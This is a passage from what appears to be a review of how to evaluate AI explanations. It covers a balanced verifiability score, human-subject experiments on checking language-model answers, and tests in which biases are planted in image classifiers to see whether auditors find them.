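Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had people give an initial answer before seeing the AI's advice. This procedure gives cleaner data, but committing to an answer first may make people more critical of the advice than they would be at work, where they see the case and the advice together.

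Every measure so far grades a decision by its outcome, which can be unfair when the outcome is partly luck. Fok and Weld describe two identical loan applications for which an AI gives the same advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so by these measures a loan officer who follows the advice both times relies on it appropriately once and overrelies once. They would rather ask whether the officer followed the AI when it was more likely than the officer to be right.

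Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn that idea into a calculation. They compare people with an ideal user who chooses between a person's own answer and the AI's, and divide the shortfall into the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely overall and the loss from following it in the wrong cases. They reanalysed Bansal and colleagues' data on law-school admission questions and found that people followed the AI more often than the ideal user would, but lost very little by doing so. They lost much more by following it on the wrong questions. For that task, an explanation that only lowered people's general trust in the AI would have helped little.

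### The balanced verifiability score

Some answers are easy to check without an explanation, so a high score on those is weak evidence that the explanation helped. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a score that accounts for this. It evaluates a language model's justification, meaning the reasoning displayed with its answer. A rater, who may be a person or another model, first judges whether the answer is correct from the question and answer alone. The same rater or a different one then judges it with the justification. The score sorts answers into true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives by comparing the first verdict with whether the answer is actually correct.

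| Cell | Model's answer | Verdict without the justification | What a good justification does |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive (FP) | Wrong | "Correct" | Exposes the error |
| True negative (TN) | Wrong | "Incorrect" | Leaves the error visible |
| False negative (FN) | Right | "Incorrect" | Shows that the answer is right |
| True positive (TP) | Right | "Correct" | Raises no false doubts |

For each cell, v is the share of answers that raters judge correctly when they have the justification. The balanced score is the plain average:

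v_bal = ¼ (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP)

Equal weighting makes wrong answers count for half of the score, however rare they are, so raters can't do well by agreeing with a model that is usually right. Answers that the raters misjudged at first also count for half, so a justification that fails on these hard cases can't score well just because there are many easy ones.

Suppose a language model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. Without justifications, raters correctly judge 800 of the right answers and 40 of the wrong ones, or 840 in total. The table shows how many they judge correctly if they then accept every answer, and if they read justifications that expose some errors but also cast doubt on some right answers.

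| Cell | Answers in the cell | Accepting everything | Mixed justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP | 60 | 0 | 36 |
| TN | 40 | 0 | 36 |
| FN | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| TP | 800 | 800 | 720 |
| Overall accuracy | | 90.0% | 85.2% |
| Balanced score | | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Accepting everything gives a balanced score of (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5. The mixed justification gives (0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.75. With this justification, raters catch 72 errors instead of 40, but they reject 120 right answers instead of 100. The justification is well ahead of blind acceptance on the balanced score but behind it on overall accuracy.

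Rejecting everything also gives 0.5. So does repeating the initial verdict every time, because the sum is then 0 + 1 + 0 + 1. A justification that changes nobody's mind therefore scores 0.5, however well the raters judged without it.

A score above 0.5 is harder to interpret, because raters can reach it without using the justification. Raters who ignore the justification and work out each problem themselves, with an 80% chance of judging the answer correctly in every cell, would score 0.80. An evaluator can check for this by having other raters judge the same answers without justifications, then calculating their score with the same cells. The difference between the two scores is the part due to the justification.

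### The study with students

Zhu and colleagues used language models as raters for most of their work, including their tests of how verifiability changes with training and model size. To see whether models could stand in for people, they recruited 19 undergraduates who had passed a test of mathematics and English. The students judged a language model's answers to competition-style mathematics problems, drawn from a set of 40 with ten for each cell of the study design. Each student judged eight answers without justifications and eight others with them, alternating between the two. They had up to four minutes per answer and could not use paper or a calculator.

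The students were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them. Each figure comes from 152 judgements, so the difference is four judgements, and the data are compatible with either a moderate benefit from the justifications or a larger harm. Half of the answers were wrong, so accepting every answer would have scored 50%. The students could clearly tell right answers from wrong ones, but nothing suggests that they needed the justifications to do it.

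Zhu and colleagues don't report a balanced score for the students, but it would probably be close to 0.81 because the four cells were the same size. The students did about as well without the justifications, so a score that high wouldn't show that the justifications helped.

The team measured agreement between students and models with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The figures are averages over three model raters.

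| Model raters' task | Models' accuracy | Kappa with students |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only, immediate verdict | 55.0% | 0.065 |
| Answer only, with reasoning first | 85.0% | 0.481 |
| Answer and justification, immediate verdict | 84.8% | 0.501 |

Zhu and colleagues attribute the poor result in the top row to a gap in ability between the students and models that answer without reasoning. The choice of problems must also have contributed. The team sorted the problems into cells by the models' immediate verdicts, so half of the 40 were chosen because such a verdict was wrong. In later experiments, they sorted answers into cells by the reasoned verdicts and used immediate verdicts for the judgements with justifications.

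The team calls the agreement high, but a kappa of 0.5 is usually considered moderate, and two raters who are both good at a task will agree fairly often even if their mistakes are unrelated. If a model is right 84.8% of the time and a student 80.9%, their mistakes are unrelated, and half of the answers they judge are correct, they will agree on about 72% of the answers, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.43. The observed 0.501 is only slightly higher. For answers without justifications, the same calculation gives 0.47, almost exactly the observed 0.481. The study therefore provides little evidence that the same justifications mislead both models and students, which would have to be true for a model to stand in for human raters. Agreement among the students would have been a useful comparison, but the team doesn't report it.

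### Small cells, time and partly right answers

Half of the score depends on the model's wrong answers, so a more accurate model leaves less data for that half. Qwen3, one of the models Zhu and colleagues tested, answered 98.0% of the competition problems correctly. At that rate, 200 questions produce about four wrong answers to split between two cells. If a cell is empty, the score is undefined.

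In the worked example, the mixed justification's score of 0.75 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.05 with 1,000 answers. With 100 answers in the same proportions, the FP cell has only six answers and the TN cell four, so the margin grows to about 0.15. An evaluator can avoid such small cells by deliberately including more wrong answers, as the student study did, and should report the size and score of each cell alongside the average.

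The balanced score also leaves out time, although Zhu and colleagues recorded how long each judgement took. A justification that takes four minutes to check can score the same as one that takes ten seconds. Fok and Weld value explanations largely for making answers quick to check. In their main example, a maze, finding a path may take a long search, but anyone can quickly check a path that the AI has drawn. A justification that takes as long to check as the problem takes to solve saves the user no time.

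Both the balanced score and the simpler reliance rates assume that an answer is either right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a language model may give sound facts with a gap in the logic, or argue for both options and recommend neither. A user can accept part of such an answer, or change it over several turns of conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest recording which parts users adopt and whether users achieve their goals. If a justification consists of separate claims, an evaluator could plant errors in some of them and score each claim separately.

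### When to weight errors by their cost

Weighting the cells equally gives individual mistakes very unequal weights. In the worked example, one mistake in the TN cell lowers the score by 1/160, which is 20 times as much as one in the TP cell (1/3,200). Nobody chose that ratio, and it would change if the model became more accurate.

The balanced score is suitable for comparing justifications when nobody knows who will use them or how serious the users' mistakes will be. A developer can also use the four cell scores to find where a justification fails. A utility based on a payoff table and the model's real error rate is better for deciding whether to give justifications to a particular group of users, because the answer may depend on how serious their mistakes are.

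Suppose that rejecting a right answer costs 1 unit and accepting a wrong one costs k. Over the 1,000 answers, the total costs are:

| Raters' approach | Total cost | If k = 1 | If k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100k | 100 | 500 |
| Judge without justifications | 60k + 100 | 160 | 400 |
| Judge with the mixed justification | 28k + 120 | 148 | 260 |

If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, people should accept every answer without reading the justifications. Reading them is better only when accepting a wrong answer is more than about 1.7 times as bad as rejecting a right one.

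A utility can also include time. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) adds a penalty for effort to the penalty for mistakes, for users who can either accept a recommendation quickly or solve the task themselves. In the example with k = 5, the justifications save 140 units compared with judging without them, or 0.14 per answer. If rejecting a right answer wastes ten minutes, that saving equals 84 seconds per answer, so the justifications are worth reading only if they add less than that to each judgement.

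## What experiments on verifying decisions have found

By 2020, studies of medical diagnosis, fake reviews and trivia questions had reported that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal and colleagues noted that in nearly all of these studies, the AI was more accurate than the people it advised, so they could improve just by agreeing with it more often. A fairer test would use an AI about as accurate as its users, so that they would gain little by agreeing with it blindly.

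### Experiments before language models

Bansal and colleagues ran such a test with 1,626 online workers and three tasks. In two of them, the beer and book reviews that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed, each person judged 50 reviews with help from a classifier that was correct on about 84% of them. In the third, each person answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, with help from a model that was correct on about 65%. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and confidence. Other groups also saw highlighted words in the reviews or short written arguments on the LSAT questions. No available software could write good arguments, so the team condensed some from a preparation book and wrote the rest. Each condition had about 100 people.

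On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, while the AI alone scored 84%. Guo and colleagues found in their reanalysis that adding explanations made almost no difference on either set of reviews. Explanations also brought no significant gain on the LSAT questions.

These averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining only the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, the explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone correctly judged the book reviews that the AI got wrong, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less after seeing it make a few obvious mistakes.

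The team also tried highlighting evidence for both answers whenever the AI's confidence was below its median. People then agreed with the AI less often on the uncertain cases, but their accuracy did not improve. General distrust could not have helped much, because the classifier got about 18 of its 25 least confident answers right in each set of reviews. Someone who rejected all 25 would have been wrong more often than right.

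*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. The combination beat people by 0.46 when they were more accurate, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when it was. One of the pooled papers found both patterns with the same study design. People classified birds correctly 81% of the time, an AI 73%, and the two together 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good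 at deciding when to trust the AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments that included explanations and those that did not, and they think researchers may wish to study explanations less. Their analysis is weak evidence for that advice because the two groups of experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. It also groups all kinds of explanation together, so if some help and others do harm, the average effect could be close to zero.

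### Whether an explanation must make the answer checkable

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people check whether the AI's answer is correct. For a single decision, it matters little how accurately the explanation describes the AI's reasoning.

Fok and Weld support this with a table of 29 earlier results. In five cases the explanation let people check the AI's answer, for example by drawing a path through a maze, and in all five the person and the AI together beat either one alone. In 21 of the other 24 cases they did not. In the remaining three, which are the experiments mentioned earlier, they did, but so did teams without explanations. The results differ sharply between the two groups, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed checking.

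The same type of explanation, such as highlighted text, can let a reader verify an answer in one task but not in another. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives Ulm as his birthplace, the reader can accept the answer at once. If it calls a film review positive and highlights praise in the opening lines, the reader still has to check whether the reviewer changed their mind later. An obviously bad reason is of limited help, because the answer may still be right and the reader must solve the problem from scratch to find out.

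Guo and colleagues reply that an explanation can help without revealing the answer. For example, the warning described earlier, which appears mostly on wrong diagnoses, improves decisions on average even though it does not prove whether any one patient's diagnosis is wrong.

Part of this dispute is about what "verification" means. Fok and Weld treat it as a matter of degree, and they expect that drawing 90% of the path through a maze would also help. If every clue to the AI's errors counts as verification, the two sides agree, and Fok and Weld's claim is true almost by definition. They really disagree only if verification means something stricter, such as establishing that a particular answer is right with less work than solving the problem.

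An experiment could test the two positions against each other by giving people the same answers with different kinds of explanation. One kind would make the answers quick to check, and the other would only indicate which answers were more likely to be wrong. A separate group would first measure how long it takes to solve the problems and to check the answers with each kind of explanation, so nobody would have to classify the explanations after seeing the results. If the second kind helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, the strict version of Fok and Weld's claim would be false.

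Fok and Weld suggest a test in which an AI recommends the nearest of three exits from a maze. They predict that drawing the shortest path to that exit will not help people check the recommendation, because they would still have to find the shortest paths to the other two. Drawing the shortest paths to all three exits should help.

### Accepting and rejecting language models' answers

More recent experiments have used language models, which can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied how people check facts that a model has extracted from documents, a common task in research reviews and legal work. Their 162 online participants each checked 15 answers about three popular-science articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were plausible errors that the team had asked the model to produce. One group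 could read the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that a keyword search ranked most relevant to the answer, and a third saw a language model's explanation but none of the article.

The three groups had similar overall accuracy: 86% with the article, 83% with the passages and 81% with explanations. People with explanations were the fastest, taking 25 seconds per correct judgement, compared with 33 for those with passages and 46 for those with the article. But they accepted 86.5% of the answers, although only 70% were right. The published rates imply that they caught about 40% of the wrong answers, while people with passages caught 81% and people with the article 74%.

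Which of these is best depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. When 30% of the answers are wrong, passages are better than explanations unless rejecting a right answer is clearly worse than accepting a wrong one. If only 5% were wrong and people behaved the same way, passages would be better only if accepting a wrong answer were at least 6.6 times as bad as rejecting a right one.

The experiment's design also put explanations at a disadvantage. The team told the model to justify each answer, right or wrong, although it sometimes objected to a wrong one. But participants had read that a different AI would check the answer and judge whether it was correct, so many of them may have relied on the explanation, thinking it was a second opinion.

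*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) asked 208 participants to consider eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each claim came with a language model's verdict and two documents of evidence, which all participants could open on the same screen. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a control group read only a sentence restating the verdict and how certain the model was. For each claim, participants chose either to use the verdict or to do more research.

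The explanations made no significant difference to how often people used right or wrong verdicts. However, the study could have missed a moderate effect because each group had about 70 people, who each saw four wrong verdicts. Given the results, explanations could still have increased the use of wrong verdicts by ten percentage points. Explanations replaced some reading. Without them, 83% of participants opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that had them.

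In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose problems that people could not easily check. They showed 125 high-school graduates eight problems each in mathematics, physics and chemistry from the entrance examination for India's elite engineering institutes. A language model had answered every problem, and half of its answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The other groups each also saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

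The table compares the three studies. The last column gives d′, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. The values are rough estimates because they come from group averages.

| Study | What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irons and colleagues | Full article | 91% | 26% | 2.0 |
| | Three passages | 84% | 19% | 1.9 |
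| | Explanation | 98% | 60% | 1.8 |
| Warren and colleagues | Documents | 73% | 36% | 1.0 |
| | Documents, explanation of verdict | 76% | 39% | 1.0 |
| | Documents, explanation of uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 1.0 |
| Palod and colleagues | Answer only | 60% | 54% | 0.2 |
| | Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 0.6 |
| | Summary of trace | 66% | 51% | 0.4 |
| | Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 0.4 |
| | Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.5 |

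In Irons and colleagues' study, the explanations hardly changed how well people could tell correct answers from incorrect ones (d′). People who read the explanations missed more errors mainly because they accepted more answers, both correct and incorrect.

Palod and colleagues' data do not support the sharp contrast they draw between arguments for and against an answer, which they conclude help people distinguish right from wrong, and other explanations, which they conclude merely persuade. People who read reasoning traces judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, the same share as people who read both sides, and their d′ was at least as high, but they accepted answers more readily. The measure that gives the paper its title, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest for people who saw no explanation, at 47%, and lowest for those who read both sides, at 41%. Each acceptance rate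 comes from only about 100 judgements, so chance alone could produce differences of seven points.

In this study, people were right less often when they found the reasoning trace helpful. They accepted 87% of the answers and were right about 56% of them when they called the trace helpful, compared with 36% and 67% when they did not.

### A large gain on law-school questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) report the clearest benefit in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 science and engineering students ten LSAT questions each, with answers from ChatGPT-5. They chose the questions so that the model answered six correctly and four incorrectly. Each condition had 20 students.

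| Students saw the model's answer and … | Accuracy | Chose the model's answer when it was right | Chose the right answer when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| its probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| the model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The model's explanations raised students' accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%, which was significantly higher than in any other condition and above the model's own 60%. Students accepted more of the model's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, but they still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

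For its explanations, the team prompted the model to write one or two sentences about each of the four options, rather than the usual justification of the chosen answer. When the model picked the wrong option, students could still read its comment on the right one.

The result needs repeating with more questions. Everyone saw the same four wrong answers, so the gain in corrections may depend on what the model happened to write about those four questions. No group worked without the AI, so the experiment does not show whether the students would have done better alone.

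The same team found no such gain on visual puzzles, in which people must work out the missing picture in a grid of shapes. Of 100 other students, those without help solved 24.6% of the puzzles. Those who saw an AI's answer solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, and adding a written explanation, a heatmap or probabilities made no significant difference. In a smaller study, 27 students answered each puzzle first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and finally after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy was 37%, then 50%, then 49%, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

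### Finding errors in the reasoning

A reader can also check an answer by looking for mistakes in the reasoning behind it. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested how well people do this with chains of reasoning about everyday moral situations, each shown with a picture. They checked the chains for flaws, then inserted one error into most of them. Each of 800 online workers read one chain and said whether it contained a factual or logical error.

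| Reasoning | Share of people who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No inserted error | 15.5% |
| A necessary step left out | 39.4% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |

People noticed omissions least often, probably because a missing step leaves no visible mistake in the text. Omissions were also the most common flaw when the team examined reasoning from six models without inserting any errors. Some of the missed omissions may be harmless, since people regularly leave out steps they consider obvious, and participants who filled in a missing step without thinking may not have regarded it as an error.

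People also reported errors more often when the wording was hedged (50.4% of chains) than when it was confident (40.5%). Both percentages include chains with no errors. People who missed an inserted error agreed with the verdict and trusted the model almost as much as those who read a flawless chain. Participants had been asked to look for errors, so readers in ordinary use might notice fewer.

Layout may make errors easier to find. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, gave 125 students worked solutions to school mathematics problems. One group read the solutions as ordinary text, while the others stepped through them as highlighted text, lines of simplified computer code, or a diagram that linked each quantity to the ones it came from.

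Students judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly with ordinary text and 85.6% with the diagram. The other two formats fell in between. However, nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 90%, better than any group. A format could therefore raise the score just by making students more suspicious.

Students also had to identify the wrong step, and suspicion alone would not help them much to do this. They found it 66.1% of the time with ordinary text and 85.2% with the diagram. This is better evidence that layout helps, but it doesn't show which feature was responsible, because all three interactive formats also had a problem summary and colours for the quantities, which the ordinary text lacked. The study also had no group without explanations, and university students can solve problems of this level themselves.

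### Why the results differ

The task explains some of the differences. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems better than visual ones, because readers of a visual puzzle have to translate the words back into shapes. But the task can't explain all of them, since one study found no gain on LSAT questions and another found a large one. Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations from Bansal and colleagues, and in their own study these raised accuracy by only 7 points, compared with 24 for the model's comments. The students and questions were held constant, so most of this gap came from the content of the explanations.

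The effort needed to check an answer may explain several of these results. Reading three relevant paragraphs is quicker than searching an article, and in Irons and colleagues' study it let people tell right answers from wrong ones almost as well. Following a solution to a competition mathematics problem may take as much effort as solving the problem, and the students in Zhu and colleagues' study judged answers no better with such solutions than without. A list of suspicious features cannot establish that an order is fraudulent, and it did not help the fraud analysts.

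It is less clear whether the comments in the LSAT study allowed students to check the answers. Fok and Weld classed Bansal and colleagues' arguments for LSAT answers as an explanation that does not allow checking. Comments on all four options may differ from these, just as drawing the paths to all three exits differs from drawing one, because someone who can compare the case for each option has less left to work out. Cohen and colleagues did not measure how long students took, so we can't tell from their study whether the comments made checking faster.

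Palod and colleagues' study comes closest to testing the reply by Guo and colleagues. When participants said they did not know how to solve a problem, they judged 47% of the answers correctly if they saw only the answer, and between 57% and 59% if they also saw a reasoning trace, a summary or arguments on both sides. A one-sided argument for the answer raised the figure only to 51%. People who cannot solve a problem can seldom establish that an answer is right, so a gain here would mean they had picked up weaker clues, but the numbers are too small to settle the matter.

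Explanations greatly increased the acceptance of wrong answers in Irons and colleagues' study but not in Warren and colleagues', possibly because of a difference in access to evidence. Irons and colleagues' participants had nothing to compare the explanations with, while Warren and colleagues' could open the documents. The explanations in Warren and colleagues' study also quoted the passages that had influenced the model, and some participants said they had noticed when an explanation did not match the evidence.

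The comparison is suggestive at best. Participants in the fact-checking study could choose to do more research, so they could easily avoid relying on a doubtful verdict. Half of the verdicts in that study were wrong, compared with 30% of the answers in the other. Warren and colleagues had no group without evidence, and Irons and colleagues had no group with both evidence and explanations. A single experiment with four groups (neither, evidence only, explanation only, both) would show whether evidence protects people from misleading explanations.

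The last candidate is how persuasive the wrong explanations are, which depends partly on the model's instructions. Irons and colleagues told their model to defend wrong answers, and people accepted 60% of them. In Palod and colleagues' study, people accepted 58% of wrong answers when they read only an argument in favour and 47% when they also read one against. Cohen and colleagues asked for comments on every option, and students corrected more errors with these comments than without them. All three results suggest that explanations mislead less when they include the case against the answer. However, in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, highlighting the evidence for both answers did not make people significantly more accurate.

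If the real system will explain its own mistakes, a study should use those mistakes and the explanations that came with them, even if collecting enough of them takes thousands of questions. A model that makes a mistake on its own may give reasons that expose it, such as a sum that doesn't add up, while a model told to defend an error planted by someone else may write a smoother argument.

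## Testing whether people can find a bias in a classifier

To test whether people can find a bias, an evaluator needs several networks, some biased and some unbiased, and must know what each one relies on. Evaluators usually train these networks specifically for the test.

### Planting a bias and checking that it took

For the hospital's printed label, a study could run as follows:

1. Train some networks on scans where the label goes with pneumonia, and others on scans where it appears equally often with and without pneumonia.
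2. Measure how much each network relies on the label.
3. Show auditors each network's outputs on the same scans, and give a random half of the auditors explanations as well.
4. Ask what, if anything, the network relies on that it shouldn't.
5. Count a hit when an auditor names the label for a biased network, and a false alarm when an auditor names any shortcut for a clean one.

The measurement in step 2 is necessary because a network trained on biased data may learn the bias weakly or not at all. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used a simple score. They took images without the planted signal that the network did not put in class j, the class that went with the signal in training. Then they added the signal and counted how many images switched to j:

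score = P( f(x with signal) = j | f(x) ≠ j )

In the study, a network counted as biased if its score was above 0.85, and as clean if its score was below 0.1 for every class and every signal used. A real network may fall between these cut-offs, for example by changing its answer on a third of the scans. Because the study left out this middle range, it can't show how strong a bias must be before people notice it.

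### Why hits alone mislead

Suppose auditors judge ten biased and ten clean networks. Some see only the outputs, some see the outputs and heatmap A, and some see the outputs and heatmap B. The invented results below are averages per auditor. The last two columns use the formulas for d′ and c given earlier, where H is now the share of biased networks that auditors report as biased, and F is the share of clean networks that they report as biased. A negative c now means that auditors lean towards reporting a bias.

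| Auditors see | Hits (of 10) | False alarms (of 10) | Correct verdicts | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 5 | 2 | 65% | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Outputs and heatmap A | 8 | 5 | 65% | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| Outputs and heatmap B | 8 | 2 | 80% | 1.68 | 0 |

Both heatmaps raise hits from 50% to 80%, so the two would score the same in a study with only biased networks. But heatmap A just makes auditors more suspicious, without helping them tell biased networks from unbiased ones. For example, it may show bright patches in the corners of the scan whether or not the network uses the label.

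Suspicion can still raise auditors' scores. Under the payoff table given earlier, where a missed bias scores 0 and a false alarm 0.5, the average scores are 0.70 for outputs only, 0.775 for heatmap A and 0.85 for heatmap B. But the evaluator could probably get heatmap A's gain by telling auditors that a missed bias is worse than a false alarm, which takes less work than building an explanation. A group that gets this instruction and no heatmap would be a useful control.

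Expert auditors may become suspicious too, because *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* reports that expertise in the subject does not prevent shifts in how much evidence people require.

Ten networks of each kind is also a small sample. If each biased network counts once, 8 hits out of 10 are compatible with a true hit rate between 44% and 97%.

### Recognising a bias and discovering one

An auditor who already suspects that the classifier relies on the printed label can easily check. She picks scans that have the label, asks for the heatmap for "pneumonia" and checks whether it highlights the corner. Without that suspicion, she has to come across scans with the label, notice it, and decide that it matters more than the other odd things she has noticed. If none of her scans have the label, the heatmaps can't highlight it.

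In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to judge bone age from X-rays of children's hands, after adding a hospital tag to the scans of children just before puberty. They compared four kinds of saliency map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, using a similarity scale where 1 means identical. For networks that relied on the tag, average similarity ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method. So the maps show a visible tag to someone who knows to look for it.

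However, the maps for clean networks also highlighted the tag when the team added one to the scan, with similarities to the ideal map between 0.46 and 0.61. With plain gradients, the similarity was 0.65 for a network that used the tag and 0.56 for one that ignored it. An auditor who treats a highlighted tag as proof will therefore wrongly flag many networks as biased. When the planted signal was a blurred background, the similarity was 0.21 at most, so the maps would have given little evidence even to an auditor who suspected the blur.

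*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to score different kinds of explanation on the same scale. The two positions are partly compatible, because explanations of biased and clean networks can differ measurably in ways that an auditor would not notice or know how to interpret.

Researchers therefore need to report which task they set, including whether participants had a list of candidate features, whether participants knew that a bias might be present or absent, and who chose the images. Hospital staff who already worry about their labels can use results on recognition, but if they want to know whether anything is wrong, they need results on discovery, where participants usually do worse.

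### Wolves and huskies

The best-known planted bias comes from the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The team showed its predictions on ten photographs to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. All but two were correct, and the mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw LIME's explanations of the same ten predictions and answered the questions again.

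Before seeing the explanations, 12 of the 27 participants mentioned snow or the background, and 25 did afterwards. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

This is an open question about an undisclosed bias, so it is closer to discovery than most later studies. But nearly half the students found the snow from the outputs alone, probably because both mistakes pointed to it. Since the same students answered twice, some of the improvement may have come from a second look. The graders also gave credit for any mention of snow, although before the explanations students had guessed at other patterns too. And there was no clean classifier, so nobody knows how many students would have blamed the background for one that looked at the animals. (In an experiment retold in *Sparks of Explainability*, Colin and colleagues later used wolves and huskies in a prediction test with proper controls.)

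Another experiment in the LIME paper had people choose between two classifiers, so general suspicion of classifiers could not help them choose correctly. Both sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The first was trained on the raw posts and used clues such as authors' names, while the second was trained on posts with many of these clues removed. The first was right more often on newsgroup posts, 94.0% against 88.6%, but less often on websites about the same subjects, 57.3% against 69.0%. Online workers saw explained posts from both classifiers side by side and chose the one they thought would do better in the real world. With every explanation method, most correctly chose the second. However, every group saw explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would have chosen correctly from the outputs alone.

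### A study with invented animals

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) supplied that baseline in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*. They generated pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in whether one pair of legs points inwards or outwards. In some pictures the legs were ambiguous, and the animal's colour helped identify it. The shape of the blocks also indicated which animal it was in most pictures, while background and posture were random.

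Because software drew the pictures, the team could change one attribute at a time and measure the effect on the trained network. Changing the block shape reversed 3.9% of its answers, and changing the posture reversed about 3.5%. Despite these similar rates, the team counted shape as relevant and posture as irrelevant, because changing the shape shifted the network's output in a consistent direction, while changing the posture shifted it either way at random. They also counted leg position and colour as relevant and background as irrelevant.

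A first study with 50 people checked that the pictures alone left room for explanations to help. The pictures were sorted by the network's output and confidence, and 49% of people recognised that colour was relevant. The main study randomly assigned 240 people to three groups. One group saw the sorted pictures. Another saw counterfactual pictures, in which an animal gradually changed until the network's answer flipped. The third saw automatically discovered concepts, shown as highlighted regions. Everyone then marked each of the five attributes as relevant or irrelevant, with a bonus of £0.40 for each right answer. The table shows the share of people who marked each attribute correctly.

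| Attribute | Relevant? | Sorted pictures | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour | Yes | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | Yes | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | No | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | No | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

People did far better by comparing pictures and outputs than by using the concepts, with which they scored below the 50% expected from guessing. A highlighted animal doesn't show whether its colour, shape or posture matters, because all three belong to the same part of the picture. Many people also expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and every time.

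The overall difference between counterfactuals and sorted pictures was not significant. Because some attributes were irrelevant, we can also estimate false alarms, where people judged an irrelevant attribute to be relevant. Averaged over attributes, counterfactuals raised hits from 79% to 91% and false alarms from 17% to 25%, so sensitivity (d′) rose only from about 1.8 to 2.0. Some of the extra false alarms arose because the counterfactuals changed the background very slightly, and 12 of the 21 people who noticed this decided that the background was relevant.

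Sixt and colleagues excluded participants whose written answers were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding. This removed 9 of the 80 who saw sorted pictures, 18 of those who saw counterfactuals and 21 of those who saw concepts. If the explanations caused some of the confusion, the remaining data make them look more useful than they are. The answer sheet listed the five attributes, so the study tested recognition, and a person who had to think of colour without a prompt might well have missed it. The study also used only one network.

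### Asking people whether they would recommend a model

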